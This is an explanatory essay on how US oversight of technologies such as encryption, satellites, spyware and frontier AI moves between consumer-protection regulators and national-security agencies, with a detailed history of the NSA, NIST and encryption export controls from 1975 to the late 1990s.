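# When technology oversight moves from consumer protection to national security agencies: the precedents and frontier AI

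## Civil regulators, security agencies, and how oversight moves between them

In the United States, civil regulators oversee most of the products that people buy. They protect consumers, physical safety or fair markets. For example, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) pursues companies that deceive or injure their customers, and the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) writes safety rules for aircraft. Security agencies are the defence, intelligence and export-control bodies that act on threats to the state. The National Security Agency (NSA) intercepts foreign communications and secures the government's own. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) is also a security agency, although it is part of the Commerce Department. It controls exports of civilian goods with military uses by deciding when a company needs a government licence to send an item or its technology to a foreign country or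 a foreign person.

Oversight of a technology can move from a civil regulator to a security agency, move back, or be shared by both. Since the 1970s officials, companies and legislators have argued over who should oversee encryption, satellites, commercial spyware, drones, and connected products such as cars and home routers. They are now arguing over frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. A civilian testing unit in the Commerce Department had a mandate to lead the government's evaluation of these models. In 2026 an executive order gave the NSA director the job of deciding which of them count as especially capable in cyber operations, according to *Who's doing what on AI security in the US government?*, a guide from Horizon, which places technical experts in federal offices.

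### One leaking camera, two agencies

Suppose a foreign company makes a cheap home camera with American chips and sells it in American shops. A flaw in the software lets anyone who knows the camera's internet address watch its video.

The FTC would ask whether the maker had treated its buyers deceptively or unfairly. Under the tests the FTC (2025) sets out, a practice is deceptive if it involves a material statement or omission that is likely to mislead a consumer who acts reasonably. It is unfair if it causes, or is likely to cause, substantial injury that consumers cannot reasonably avoid and that benefits to consumers or competition do not outweigh. A camera labeled "secure" whose feed is open to the internet would probably be a clear case of deception.

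Something very close to this happened with TRENDnet, which sold cameras for uses ranging from home security to baby monitoring. Faulty software left the cameras open to strangers. The order that the FTC (2014) approved required the company to tell customers about the problem and the software update that fixed it, and to give them two years of free technical support. The company also had to set up a security programme and obtain an outside assessment of it every two years for 20 years.

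FTC investigations are normally private, but the case becomes public once the commissioners have "reason to believe" that a company has broken the law and issue a complaint. If the company settles, the FTC usually puts the proposed order out for 30 days of public comment. If the company contests the complaint, an administrative law judge hears the evidence in something like a trial. The company can appeal to the full Commission, then to a federal appeals court, and can then ask the Supreme Court to hear the case. Camera owners depend on the agency to act for them because they cannot sue under the FTC Act themselves, as *Statutory Authority and Laws Enforced*, a chapter of a legal handbook, points out.

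The public can learn a good deal from such a case. When the FTC charged Ring, Amazon's home-camera company, in 2023, it alleged that an employee had watched thousands of videos of female customers in bedrooms and bathrooms, and that hackers had accessed the accounts of about 55,000 US customers. The proposed order, which needed a federal court's approval, required Ring to pay $5.8 million for refunds and to delete data and algorithms derived from videos it had reviewed unlawfully. The FTC later sent 117,044 payments.

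BIS would have no reason to investigate the leak. Export controls serve national security, foreign policy, the non-proliferation of weapons of mass destruction and other U.S. interests, according to a summary of the regulations by the D.C. Circuit (2022), a federal appeals court. Household privacy is a matter for other agencies. BIS would take an interest if, for example, officials came to suspect that the manufacturer was passing footage to a foreign intelligence service.

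In that event BIS could put the manufacturer on the Entity List, its list of foreign organisations that may not receive US goods without a licence. The standard in the Code of Federal Regulations (2014) is "reasonable cause to believe, based on specific and articulable facts" that the organisation has taken part in activities contrary to US national security or foreign policy, or poses a significant risk of doing so. This standard does not require anyone to show that a consumer was harmed. The conduct also need not involve goods under BIS's control, as BIS explained in the Federal Register (2008) when it widened the rule.

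After the listing, an American chip supplier would need a licence from BIS to send the manufacturer any item the entry covered. BIS can also impose the same requirement without a public listing, by sending a particular exporter what lawyers call an "is-informed" letter. People who have the manufacturer's camera at home might never learn of that letter.

Outsiders have much less power to challenge this process. Congress exempted most export-control work from the usual rules on public comment and court review (U.S. Code, *Title 50—War and National Defense*). A listed company can petition the Commerce Department, and it can try to sue on the narrower ground that officials exceeded their legal powers. Changji Esquel, a Chinese textile company, did both after BIS listed it in 2020 over forced labour, a finding it disputed. It was still on the list when the D.C. Circuit (2022) heard its case, and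 the court refused to halt the listing temporarily (MLex, *US appeals court rejects injunction in Changji Esquel Textile case*, 2022). Moloney (2025), who wants to preserve BIS's authority, nonetheless finds that listings often lack transparency and involve long delays.

The two agencies would fix different problems. An FTC order could get the cameras patched, but it would bind only the manufacturer, not a foreign government that could compel the manufacturer to hand over footage. A BIS listing would put pressure on the manufacturer but leave existing cameras in place and still leaking. It might even delay the repair if that required American parts or software. BIS also has a separate power, outside export control, to keep foreign technology out of the US market, which it has used on connected cars. That power also depends on risk to the country and doesn't get buyers a refund.

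### Four patterns, and how to tell them apart

Who can block an activity, under which statute, and who can overrule that decision are a better guide to how legal authority over a technology has changed than headlines about an agency "taking over".

In a transfer, legal authority passes from one agency to another. The new agency approves or refuses applications under its own statute, and the old one can no longer block or reverse its decisions. Congress did this in 1998, when it moved export licensing for communications satellites from the Commerce Department to the State Department, which licenses arms exports.

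When a security layer is added, the civil regulator can still refuse approval under its old statute, but a security body gains a veto, a list or a review of its own. Telecommunications licences show the weaker form, in which the security body only advises. Since the late 1990s, the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) has referred applications from companies with foreign owners to a group of security and law-enforcement departments that lawyers nicknamed "Team Telecom". *National Security Creep in Corporate Transactions* (Eichensehr and Hwang, 2023) recounts how a 2020 executive order turned the group into a formal committee. The committee advises the FCC to grant a licence, attach conditions or refuse, and the FCC decides. In the stronger form, the security body can block a product whatever the regulator decides.

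In a split, two agencies divide oversight of one technology by user, seller or risk. Each can block activity in its own area but cannot overrule the other. Oversight of commercial spyware is divided this way. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) acts against apps for tracking a partner's phone, while the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) has restricted companies that sell hacking tools to governments.

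A return moves authority from a security body back to a civil or commercial one. The security body may keep a say in the decision, but it can no longer refuse approval itself. Authority over exports of most communications satellites went back to Commerce in 2014. However, BIS, the Commerce bureau that licenses these exports, is itself a security agency, so an exporter who moves there from the State Department's arms rules gets lighter licensing but still answers to an export-control body. Commerce can also lose a dispute over its own licence, because the U.S. Code allows an interagency committee to settle disagreements between departments about communications satellite licences by majority vote.

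### Why issues move

The best-known theory comes from international relations. Barry Buzan, Ole Wæver and Jaap de Wilde set it out most fully in their 1998 book *Security: A New Framework for Analysis*. They argue that a matter becomes a security issue through what people say and accept about it, a process they call securitization. An actor, usually a political leader, presents something as a threat to the survival of something people value. McDonald (2008), in *Securitization and the Construction of Security*, stresses that this step alone is only a "securitising move". The move succeeds when the relevant audience consents, and officials can then take emergency measures that normal politics would have ruled out. Wæver also described the reverse, desecuritization, in which an issue leaves the security agenda and returns to ordinary debate.

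A senator makes a securitising move by saying that a foreign government can use the leaking camera to see into American homes. The move succeeds if Congress then bans the camera without asking whether any owner was harmed, and fails if Congress takes no interest and the FTC settles the case, even though the camera is the same.

Nobody has clearly said who the audience is or how to tell when it has accepted a claim, a criticism that recurs through *'Securitization' revisited*, a review of the field. One study in the review distinguishes moral support from a formal mandate. Tony Blair, for example, took Britain into Iraq in 2003 with Parliament's vote but without public opinion behind the war. For disputes about agencies, the formal mandate seems more useful, since legislators and presidents grant legal authority. Another scholar proposed a change of policy as the sign of acceptance, which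 is close to circular if the policy change is also what needs explaining. McDonald adds that the theory focuses on dramatic moments of speech and neglects slow change and bureaucratic routine, and much of export control is bureaucratic routine.

A simpler explanation may be that the threat is real and new. Realist scholars of security start from that assumption, and recent AI policy gives them some support. Horizon attributes the current mix of agencies to what frontier models can do in cyber operations, and expects a different mix if models had a comparable effect on biology. If the choice of agencies depends on capabilities in this way, rhetoric cannot be the whole explanation.

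Expertise is another possible explanation. The NSA has one of the government's strongest groups of technical experts in cybersecurity, and some of the relevant facts are classified, so a civil regulator may be unable to judge the risk alone. Yet the same executive order gave a leading role to the Treasury, which six months earlier had done very little on AI policy. Its Secretary had been among the most active voices on the subject, which suggests that energy and access to the president also matter.

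Agencies also compete for missions, staff and money. In 2026, AI evaluation was reportedly shifting from the Commerce Department's testers towards the NSA, and OpenAI publicly argued that a civilian agency should keep it. This is weak evidence that the agencies were competing, since the public complaint came from a company with its own preferences about who inspects its models.

The explanation that has predicted best so far is that officials use the statute that already works. In *Existing authorities for oversight of frontier AI models*, Bullock, Van Arsdale and colleagues (2024) reviewed the laws that the US government might use on AI without a new act of Congress. They judged export controls likely to see further use. They thought the FTC's consumer-protection powers were unlikely to support licensing, though perhaps useful for tracking what developers do. Two years later, Commerce used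 export controls to restrict foreign access to a particular frontier model. The FTC has to show deception or injury, usually after the fact, whereas BIS can require a licence before anything has gone wrong.

Eichensehr and Hwang coined the term "national security creep" for the growth of security review over cross-border deals. Much of this review is done by the Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States (CFIUS), an interagency committee chaired by the Treasury. CFIUS once concentrated on deals with obvious security implications, such as foreign-government investment in defence contractors. In 2018 Congress extended its reach to non-controlling stakes in companies that hold critical technology, critical infrastructure or sensitive personal data. The following year, CFIUS made a Chinese company give up its 60% stake in the dating app Grindr. CFIUS gave no public reason, but journalists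 speculated that it feared for the private data of US officials. The FTC ordinarily handles cases of dating apps mishandling intimate data, but Grindr's Chinese ownership brought in CFIUS.

Part of this fits securitization well. *National Security Creep in Cross-Border Investments* (Eichensehr and Hwang, 2022) describes a bipartisan shift towards framing economic issues in security terms, and Congress plainly accepted that framing. But Congress repeatedly granted broad authority through ordinary legislation and pressed officials to use it; the executive did not seize emergency powers. Congress also left "national security" undefined in the CFIUS statute, which made each new use of the statute easier than passing a new law. This looks more like the slow change McDonald describes than a break with normal politics.

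Eichensehr and Hwang decline to say whether the creep is good or bad, partly because the government discloses so little about its concerns in particular deals that scholars have few documents to examine. This secrecy also makes it hard to choose between the explanations, since an outsider would need the security agency's undisclosed evidence to know whether a threat was real or only well presented.

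### The cases in outline

"Migration from consumer protection to national security" describes some of the cases much better than others. Encryption began under security control, and the long fight was over how much of it to release to civilians. Commerce took over control of most encryption exports in 1996 but had never held it before, so that case is a return to civil oversight only in a loose sense. Sellers of satellite imagery had security conditions in their licences from the start. Drones, personal data, cars and routers fit the phrase more closely, since civil regulators oversaw them first and mostly still do. Frontier AI fits it only in part, because the Commerce Department's testers, now the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), worked by voluntary agreement with developers and could not refuse anything.

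| Technology | Starting agency | Later agency | Pattern |
|---|---|---|---|
| Encryption standards | NSA | National Bureau of Standards (now NIST) for civilian systems; NSA for classified ones | Split |
| Encryption exports | State Department, with NSA advice | BIS | Return, loosely |
| Communications satellite exports | Commerce | State Department, then BIS | Transfer, then return |
| Satellite imagery | Commerce, with defence and foreign-policy conditions | The same, with lighter conditions | Added layer from the start |
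| Commercial spyware | FTC | FTC for consumer apps; BIS for sellers to governments | Split |
| Drones | FAA | FAA, plus an FCC list based on security findings | Added layer |
| Personal data | FTC | FTC, plus the Justice Department's security division | Added layer |
| Connected cars | Road-safety regulator | The same, plus BIS | Added layer |
| Home routers | FTC and FCC | The same, plus an FCC list based on security findings | Added layer |
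| Frontier AI | CAISI, by voluntary agreement | CAISI, plus NSA and BIS | Added layer, still in dispute |

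## Encryption research and standards, 1975 to 1989

Encryption turns a readable message into scrambled text that only someone with the right key can turn back. The key is a string of binary digits, or bits. When a bank tells a cash machine to pay out money, it can run the message and the key through a set of rules, called an algorithm, and send the result over an ordinary telephone line. The machine holds the same key and reverses the steps. An eavesdropper who knows the algorithm but not the key can still try every possible key. A longer key makes this search harder, because each extra bit doubles the number of keys to try.

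Until the 1970s hardly anyone outside government wanted encryption, and the NSA had a near-monopoly on American expertise in it. The agency's two missions conflicted, because a strong cipher on the open market protects American messages but also foreign ones that the NSA would like to read. Demand from banks and computer networks broke the monopoly. In 1971 Lloyds Bank in London asked IBM how to secure its cash dispensers, and an IBM researcher sent it a cipher called Lucifer. Meanwhile the National Bureau of Standards (NBS), the Commerce Department agency that set computer standards for federal offices, decided that the government needed a single method for encrypting its unclassified data.

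### The Data Encryption Standard

NBS had the legal authority to set a standard but lacked the expertise to judge one. It invited companies to submit algorithms in 1973 and 1974, and asked the NSA to evaluate the submissions. Opinion inside the NSA was divided on whether to help. Those in favour argued that securing American communications mattered more in the long run than reading an enemy's. Officials also saw that one dominant standard might drive out competing products and leave the agency with fewer ciphers to worry about.

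IBM's reworked version of Lucifer won and became the Data Encryption Standard (DES) in 1977. The NSA had pressed for a 48-bit key and IBM for a 64-bit one, and they compromised on 56 bits, which allows about 72 quadrillion keys. NBS officials said that their existing machines would need 17,000 years to try them all, according to the Senate Select Committee on Intelligence's *Involvement of NSA in the Development of the Data Encryption Standard* (1978). Academic critics were more worried about purpose-built machines. One scientist argued that by 1990 a $72 million machine could try every key in a day. The same machine would need up to 256 days for a 64-bit key and less than six minutes for a 48-bit one.

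Critics also suspected a "trapdoor", a hidden weakness that only the NSA could use. NBS held a workshop in September 1976 to get expert opinion on the algorithm's mathematics. Branstad, Gait and Katzke wrote it up in *Workshop on Cryptography in Support of Computer Security*. The experts thought the algorithm sound, but IBM would not give them all of its design criteria. IBM said the NSA's tests had turned up sensitive information, which the NSA had asked it not to discuss in public.

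The Senate committee concluded that the NSA had not tampered with the algorithm's design. It found that the agency had convinced IBM that a shorter key was enough and had helped indirectly with the "S-boxes", the part of the algorithm that governs its repeated scrambling steps. The committee published only a short summary of a classified study, so critics could not verify its conclusion.

Later evidence supported the committee's view that DES had no trapdoor, but also the critics' view that its key was too short. Around 1990 academic cryptographers published a powerful new attack. An IBM designer then disclosed that his team had known of the attack in 1974, had built the S-boxes to resist it, and had kept this secret. In 1998 the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital-rights group, built a machine for less than $250,000 that found a DES key in 56 hours. The standard had by then been in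 use for 21 years, and most of the scientists whom the Senate committee consulted had vouched for it for five to ten.

### Attempts to restrain research

In November 1976 Whitfield Diffie and Martin Hellman of Stanford University published "New Directions in Cryptography". With earlier ciphers, two people had to share a secret key before they could communicate securely. Diffie and Hellman proposed that each person publish one key, which anyone could use to encrypt a message to that person, and keep a matching private key to decrypt it. The NSA regarded the technique as classified, although it acknowledged that they had developed it without access to classified material.

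The NSA had little power to stop such work, and sometimes claimed more than it had. In April 1977 two of its officials visited the National Science Foundation (NSF), a civilian agency that funded university research in the field. They suggested that a presidential directive gave the NSA "control" over all cryptographic work, according to the House Committee on Government Operations' *The Government's Classification of Private Ideas* (1980). NSF's lawyers had examined a similar claim two years earlier and found no legal basis for it. One of the visitors later said they would have to get a law passed. NSF agreed to send the NSA grant proposals for technical comment. Three weeks later an NSA official thanked NSF for agreeing to consider the "security implications" of grants. The head of the NSF division denied having agreed to this.

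That July, Joseph Meyer wrote to the Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers (IEEE), which was about to hold a symposium at Cornell University, to warn that papers on encryption might break the arms-export rules. Those rules covered technical data as well as equipment. The National Academies' *Cryptography's Role in Securing the Information Society* (1996) explains that officials had applied them to open scientific meetings inside the United States because foreigners might be listening. Meyer gave only his home address, but journalists soon found that he worked for the NSA.

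The symposium went ahead in October. According to Stanford CIS, the programme included work by Hellman's students Steve Pohlig and Ralph Merkle. Faculty advisers presented some students' papers so that the universities would support the students if the government prosecuted. The government took no action. The Senate committee found that Meyer had acted on his own initiative, and no later evidence has contradicted this. But he had also been promoting the same idea inside the NSA, where officials were considering it among other ways to keep cryptography from becoming public.

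The NSA did have power over patents. Under a 1951 law, the Patent Office had to keep an invention secret if the head of a defence agency judged that disclosure would harm national security. In April 1978 George Davida, a computer scientist at the University of Wisconsin–Milwaukee, received a secrecy order for an encryption device he had developed with NSF support. He faced a $10,000 fine and two years in prison if he told anyone but federal agents how it worked. The order did not include a reason, a duration or instructions for appealing.

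Davida's university protested and the press took up the case. The NSA had the order lifted in June, as Higher Education Daily's *Universities, Researches Make Little from Patented Inventions* (1978) reported that month. Admiral Bobby Inman, NSA director since the previous July, called the order a bureaucratic error by middle managers, since the material had already appeared in print. He set up a panel of senior staff to review such requests. The panel disagreed over a cheap voice scrambler that Carl Nicolai and his partners in Seattle wanted to sell. Inman imposed secrecy anyway, on the principle that the agency should err on the side of national security when in doubt. That order lasted until October.

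Inman then became the first NSA director to argue his case in public, in an interview with *Science* in 1978 and a speech in January 1979. The NSA argued that published research could prompt foreign governments to replace ciphers that it could read, and could expose principles on which American codes relied. Inman could not give examples without revealing which codes those were. He wanted a power similar to the government's existing power to classify private work on atomic energy. His lawyers drafted a bill for a board that could suppress cryptographic information for up to five years, but the bill made no progress. President Carter had meanwhile given the Commerce Department the job of protecting sensitive civilian information. A study for NTIA, the Commerce agency responsible for telecommunications, countered that the weakness of civilian networks might itself be a growing threat to national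 security.

The NSA also sought a role in cryptography research by offering to fund it. In August 1980 NSF told Leonard Adleman, one of the inventors of the RSA public-key cipher, that it would not fund parts of his proposal. Inman telephoned him the next day and said the NSA wanted to fund the work instead. Adleman refused, fearing that the agency would classify his results or cut off his funding. Susan Landau, in *Primes, Codes and the National Security Agency*, describes the shock among mathematicians, who had been free of government restraint until then. NSF gave Adleman his grant that December, on condition that he give it up to 60 days to review any results that might need classifying before he published them.

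### Voluntary review, 1981

Inman had by then turned to persuasion. On a visit to Berkeley, he made no progress with a hostile faculty until the vice chancellor, Michael Heyman, asked them to suppose the admiral was telling the truth and to say what they would do about it. The talks that followed led the American Council on Education, a universities' association, to set up the Public Cryptography Study Group in 1980. Its nine members included mathematicians, computer scientists, university administrators and the NSA's general counsel.

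The group considered compulsory review and rejected it. Wallerstein (1982) explains in *Voluntary Restraints on Research with National Security Implications* that members, who had neither sought nor received security clearances, did not feel able to judge how much secrecy was necessary, and that they thought researchers would cooperate more readily with a voluntary system. In May 1978 the Justice Department had advised the White House that the arms-export rules were unconstitutional where they restrained private scientists from disclosing cryptographic ideas, although a narrower review with proper safeguards might be lawful. The House committee found that the public members still had not received this important opinion in September 1980, so they were negotiating without it.

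Under the scheme the group recommended in 1981, the NSA would consult the technical societies, say which areas of research it wanted to review, and invite authors to send it their manuscripts when they submitted them to a journal. It would return each paper promptly and explain, as far as it could, any changes, deletions or delay it wanted. An author who disagreed could appeal to a committee of five, two appointed by the NSA director and three by the president's science adviser. Even after the committee's review, neither the author nor the journal would have to comply.

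Hellman, who had been one of the NSA's sharpest critics, voted for the plan. Davida, the only dissenter, argued that nobody could reliably separate basic research from knowledge useful against real systems, and that a voluntary scheme could be a first step toward a compulsory one.

By 1982 the NSA had handled about 46 papers. It judged that two had implications for national security, and Wallerstein reports that both cases ended to everyone's satisfaction. The field produced fewer than 100 papers a year, so 46 is a substantial number, but Wallerstein did not count the authors who declined to take part. The NSA was therefore restrained with the papers it saw, though the figures give little indication of how many it missed. The feared censorship did not happen, and the NSA even helped to lift a secrecy order on a patent application by Adi Shamir, another of RSA's inventors.

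The NSA was less satisfied with the scheme. It feared that a "blockbuster" result would slip through because journals were reviewing papers at the same time as its own staff, and it expected this danger to grow as business drew more people into the field. Wallerstein thought the scheme depended on unusual conditions: a few dozen researchers who mostly knew each other, an agency that understood their work, and very few troublesome papers. The first condition disappeared as the field grew, which is probably the main reason the scheme faded.

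In 1989 the NSA asked Xerox not to publish a paper on encryption by Merkle, the former Stanford student, but the request failed to keep it private. A copy reached the programmer John Gilmore, who posted it on the internet. Inman later thought that he should have worried less about academic research and asked how soon the new systems would be available, according to *An Early History of the Crypto Wars* (Sean, 2015), a post on a security company's blog. In 2026 the government nonetheless chose voluntary NSA review again, this time for AI models.

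### Who sets civilian standards

In 1984 President Reagan signed National Security Decision Directive 145 (NSDD-145). According to EPIC's *Computer Security Act of 1987*, it gave the NSA control over government computer systems that held "sensitive but unclassified" information, and a further directive from Reagan's national security adviser, John Poindexter, extended this control to systems outside government. On paper, this transferred authority from NBS to the NSA. EPIC, a privacy group that opposed both directives, obtained an internal memo in which an assistant to the NSA's director wrote that the agency had "engineered" NSDD-145.

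The directive had some support outside the NSA. *The Potential Impact of National Security Decision Directive 145 on Civil Agencies* (1985), by Congress's auditors at GAO, called it a positive step towards protecting sensitive information. Representative Jack Brooks and his allies objected to a military intelligence agency deciding what happened to unclassified information. Brooks had sponsored the 1965 law that gave NBS its role in computer standards, and his committee had investigated the Davida case. The CIA's *Update on Computer Security Legislation* noted that an early version of their bill included an advisory board as a civilian counterpart to the structure that NSDD-145 had set up.

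U.S. Congress' *Computer Security Act of 1987* (1988), which became law that January, assigned NBS responsibility for developing security standards for federal computer systems. The NSA kept responsibility for classified systems and certain others related to defence, but could give only technical help with the rest. GAO noted in testimony on the bill that the government could still draw fully on the NSA's expertise while a civil agency had the final say. Congress thus undid the transfer and wrote the split between civilian and classified systems into statute. NBS became the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) later that year.

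NIST still needed the NSA's cryptographers, and in 1989 the two agencies signed a memorandum that set up a technical working group with three members from each. The group was to review security techniques for civilian systems before NIST made them public, to ensure they were consistent with national security. If the agencies could not agree within 60 days, either could take the matter to the secretaries of commerce and defence. The NSA could now delay a civilian standard in private and appeal to its own cabinet secretary, two powers the Act had not given it. EPIC argues that the memorandum purported to hand back to the NSA the authority that Congress had just given NIST. That slightly overstates the change, because NIST still issued the standards and the NSA had no formal veto.

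### Dual_EC_DRBG and the cost to trust

The danger of this dependence became clear much later. In 2006 NIST published a standard for random number generators, the programs that produce the unpredictable digits computers use to make keys. If an attacker can predict those digits, the length of the key no longer matters. One of the generators in the standard, Dual_EC_DRBG, came from the NSA.

It uses an elliptic curve, a type of equation whose solutions, called points, can be added together and multiplied by whole numbers. The standard fixed two points, *P* and *Q*. At each step the generator uses a secret number *s* to compute *sQ*, releases all but 16 bits of one coordinate as output, and then computes *sP* to get its next secret number. If whoever picked the points had arranged for *P* to equal *dQ* and kept the number *d*, that person could multiply *sQ* by *d* to get *sP*, and from that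 work out the next secret number and all later output. Recovering *sQ* from the output would mean trying only about 65,000 possibilities for the missing bits, which a computer can do quickly.

Dan Shumow and Niels Ferguson, two Microsoft researchers, pointed this out in 2007, but they could not tell whether anyone had *d*. In September 2013 newspapers reported that the NSA had deliberately put a weakness into the standard, citing documents leaked by the former NSA contractor Edward Snowden. Within days NIST advised people to stop using the generator, and it later removed it. Nobody has published *d*, so the evidence against the NSA consists of the leaked documents and the generator's design.

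Outsiders suspected a trapdoor in DES design choices that the NSA would not explain, but those choices turned out to strengthen the cipher. Similar suspicions about Dual_EC_DRBG were apparently correct. Outside experts could not distinguish the two cases using only the published standards. The damage also affected the NSA's protective work. Its information-security staff had been helping to improve the security of domestic communications since before the late 1990s, according to *NSA's Efforts to Secure Private Sector Telecommunications Infrastructure* (2015), and most of the public had never heard of this work. In 2014 a panel of outside experts advised NIST to hire more cryptographers so that it could assess the NSA's advice and reject it when necessary.

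## Encryption exports, 1991 to 2000 and after

The State Department decided which ciphers American companies could sell abroad, while NIST and the NSA argued over which ones civil agencies should use. State's arms-export rules put encryption software on the US Munitions List, alongside tanks and body armour. Companies needed a licence to export a product that kept information secret, unless State ruled that it belonged on the Commerce Department's more lenient list of civilian goods with military uses. State relied on the NSA for technical review and usually followed its advice.

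The government had two aims in controlling encryption exports, according to the National Research Council's *Export Controls* (1996), a chapter of the National Academies report on cryptography. Intelligence officials accepted that encryption would eventually reduce what they could read, but wanted to delay that. They also wanted to watch and influence the market, which the controls let them do because any company that hoped to export had to explain its product to the government.

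Exporters faced very different rules depending on which list their product was on. State had no deadline for deciding on a licence and could refuse on general grounds such as the national interest. Commerce had 120 days, needed specific grounds, and by law had to consider whether foreign buyers could get an equivalent elsewhere. By 1990 officials had released from State's control products that only verified identities or detected tampering, and had exempted bank payment systems of any strength. Software that kept ordinary messages and files secret mostly stayed with State.

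### The 40-bit limit

In 1992 the government reached an agreement with the Software Publishers Association. State would release mass-market software to Commerce if it encrypted data with either of two commercial ciphers, RC2 and RC4, and a key of at most 40 bits. State also set a 512-bit limit on the public keys that two computers use to agree on that secret key. Public keys have to be longer because an attacker breaks them by solving a mathematical problem, such as factoring a large number, which is much quicker than trying every key. State published these conditions in a departmental newsletter and could change them without inviting public comment. The National Research Council committee found no analytical basis for the 40-bit limit and thought it was most likely a political compromise.

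A 40-bit key has 2^40 possible values, about 1.1 trillion. DES keys have 56 bits, so trying them all takes 2^16, or 65,536, times as much work. A machine that could try every 40-bit key in one second would need about 18 hours to try every 56-bit key. It would need about ten billion billion years to try every 128-bit key, the length that some American software already used within the United States.

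| Date | Key | Machines | Time to find the key | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Summer 1995 | 40-bit | About 120 workstations and a few parallel computers in France | 8 days | Existing machines |
| January 1996 | 40-bit | One graphics computer | Under 8 days | $83,000 to buy; $584 per key |
| January 1997 | 40-bit | About 250 idle workstations at Berkeley | Under 3.5 hours | Existing machines |
| June 1997 | 56-bit | 15,000 to 20,000 volunteers' computers | 5 months | Volunteers' spare time |
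| February 1998 | 56-bit | Tens of thousands of volunteers' computers | 39 days | Volunteers' spare time |
| July 1998 | 56-bit | One purpose-built machine | 56 hours | Under $250,000 |

The cost of breaking export encryption fell quickly. Golombek (1996), in *Single computer breaks 40-bit RC4 in under 8 days*, announced that an MIT undergraduate had cut the estimate for Netscape's version from $10,000 to $584. A year later the security company RSA offered prizes for breaking keys of various lengths, and Goldberg (1997), in *Last nail for US crypto export policy?*, reported that a Berkeley graduate student had won the 40-bit prize almost immediately.

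Interhack's *What DESCHALL Means* estimates that the volunteers who found the first 56-bit DES key in 1997 had enough computers to search for a 40-bit key in about 78 seconds. In 1998 the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF) built a machine to rebut officials who had said that breaking one DES message would take multimillion-dollar computer networks months. The machine tested 88 billion keys a second, fast enough to search every 40-bit key in about 12 seconds. It found a DES key after about a quarter of the full search, which was sooner than average. Dr. Dobb's Journal's *The Current State of DES* (1998) put the average at 4.5 days.

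The limit also weakened encryption inside the United States, where no law restricted it. About half of the industry's sales were abroad, and supporting two versions of a product cost more than supporting one. Netscape sold a strong version of its browser in shops, but most Americans used the version it put on the internet, which had to meet the export limit because foreigners could download it. Microsoft shipped Windows NT 4 worldwide with a 40-bit module that American customers could replace, though the National Research Council committee expected that many would not.

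### PGP and the Clipper chip

In 1991 Phil Zimmermann, a programmer in Colorado, wrote an email encryption program called Pretty Good Privacy (PGP) and gave it away. Other people posted it on the internet, and copies soon spread abroad. Federal investigators spent about three years examining whether this amounted to exporting munitions without a licence. Prosecutors dropped the case in January 1996 without charging Zimmermann or giving a reason, so no court ruled on the question. The investigation did little to contain the program. MIT Press printed its source code as a book in 1995, and two years later volunteers in Europe scanned the printed code of a newer version and rebuilt the software from it.

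The Clinton administration wanted people to have strong encryption that the government could still open. In April 1993 it announced the Clipper chip, a device for telephones that used Skipjack, a secret NSA cipher with 80-bit keys. Each chip had its own permanent key. NIST and an office of the Treasury would each hold half of it. At the start of a call, the chip sent the key for that call, encrypted with the chip's permanent key. Investigators with a warrant could collect both halves of the permanent key, decrypt the call's key and listen.

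Matt Blaze of AT&T Bell Laboratories found a way round this in 1994. A receiving chip accepted the block if it passed a 16-bit check, which a random block would pass once in 65,536 attempts. A user could therefore generate random blocks until one passed, which took about 42 minutes on average, and then make calls that investigators could not unlock. Foreign customers also had little reason to buy a telephone whose keys the US government held, and Clipper sold very poorly. From 1995 officials offered looser export terms to companies that deposited keys with approved outside bodies, an arrangement known as key escrow and later as key recovery.

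### The move to Commerce in 1996

Congress had asked the National Research Council (NRC) for an independent study, and the council's committee reported in May 1996. Most members had received security clearances and classified briefings, but the committee concluded that the public could debate the policy without classified information. The Center for Democracy and Technology (CDT), a civil-liberties group, publicised this finding at once in *NRC Report Calls Admin Crypto Policy Into Question* (1996). Gilmore (1996), in *NRC Cryptography Report*, circulated the committee's recommendations that no law should bar any form of encryption inside the United States and that the government should progressively relax export controls but not eliminate them.

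The committee wanted companies to be able to export 56-bit DES easily. American Banker's *Banks May Benefit from Call for Stronger Encryption* reported that the White House was unenthusiastic about even that. Vice President Al Gore said in July that looser controls depended on industry accepting key escrow.

In November President Clinton moved commercial encryption to Commerce with Executive Order 13026, the White House's *Administration of Export Controls on Encryption Products* (1996). Companies gained much less from the move than they might have. The order suspended Commerce's duty to consider whether similar products were available abroad, on the ground that the facts could not be discussed publicly or in court without involving classified information. The State, Defense, Energy and Justice departments and the arms-control agency gained the right to review licence applications. Justice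 also became a voting member of the interagency committees that settled disputes, so the FBI's concern about wiretaps was formally represented alongside the NSA's concern about foreign intelligence. In a separate memorandum, Clinton said that encryption should return to the munitions list if a new export statute could not maintain adequate controls.

Commerce now issued the licences but did not control the policy. Its new rules let companies export 56-bit products for two years if they committed to building key recovery. Most computer companies had rejected that condition, according to The Independent's *Security fears give hackers an easy ride in US*. CDT's *President Takes First Steps Towards Clipper 3.1.1* (1996) described the plan as a continuation of Clipper that would institutionalise global surveillance without privacy safeguards.

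One clause of the order required officials to control encryption software for its "functional capacity" rather than for any informational value. The clause had a legal purpose, because government lawyers were by then defending lawsuits that depended on this distinction.

### Whether source code is speech

Programmers write source code in a language such as C, which trained people can read. Software then converts it into object code, the binary instructions that a computer runs. The First Amendment protects speech, and courts are especially hostile to "prior restraint", a requirement that people get official permission before they publish. An export licence for source code looks like a prior restraint if the code is speech, but is an ordinary trade control if the code is a machine.

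Philip Karn, an engineer, asked the State Department whether he could export Bruce Schneier's textbook *Applied Cryptography*, which printed the source code of several ciphers. The department said he could export it freely, but then ruled that a diskette containing the same code was a munition. Karn sued, and the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia ruled against him in *Karn v. US Dept. of State* (1996). Judge Charles Richey held that Congress had barred courts from reviewing the department's classification. He assumed that the code was speech but upheld the control because the government was targeting what the diskette could do rather than the ideas on it. Karn argued that the ciphers were already available abroad. Richey replied that this was a disagreement with the president's foreign policy, which he would not examine. An appeals court sent the case back in 1997, after the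 Commerce Department had taken over the rules.

Daniel Bernstein had more success. As a doctoral student at Berkeley, he wrote an encryption method called Snuffle, partly to show that the export rules were absurd. The rules controlled encryption programs but not one-way hash functions, a common tool in computing, and Snuffle turned any such function into a cipher. The State Department told him he needed a licence to publish his academic paper, source code or instructions in English, though it later exempted the paper. Judge Marilyn Hall Patel ruled in April 1996 that source code was speech. She struck down the State Department's rules that December and the Commerce Department's in August 1997.

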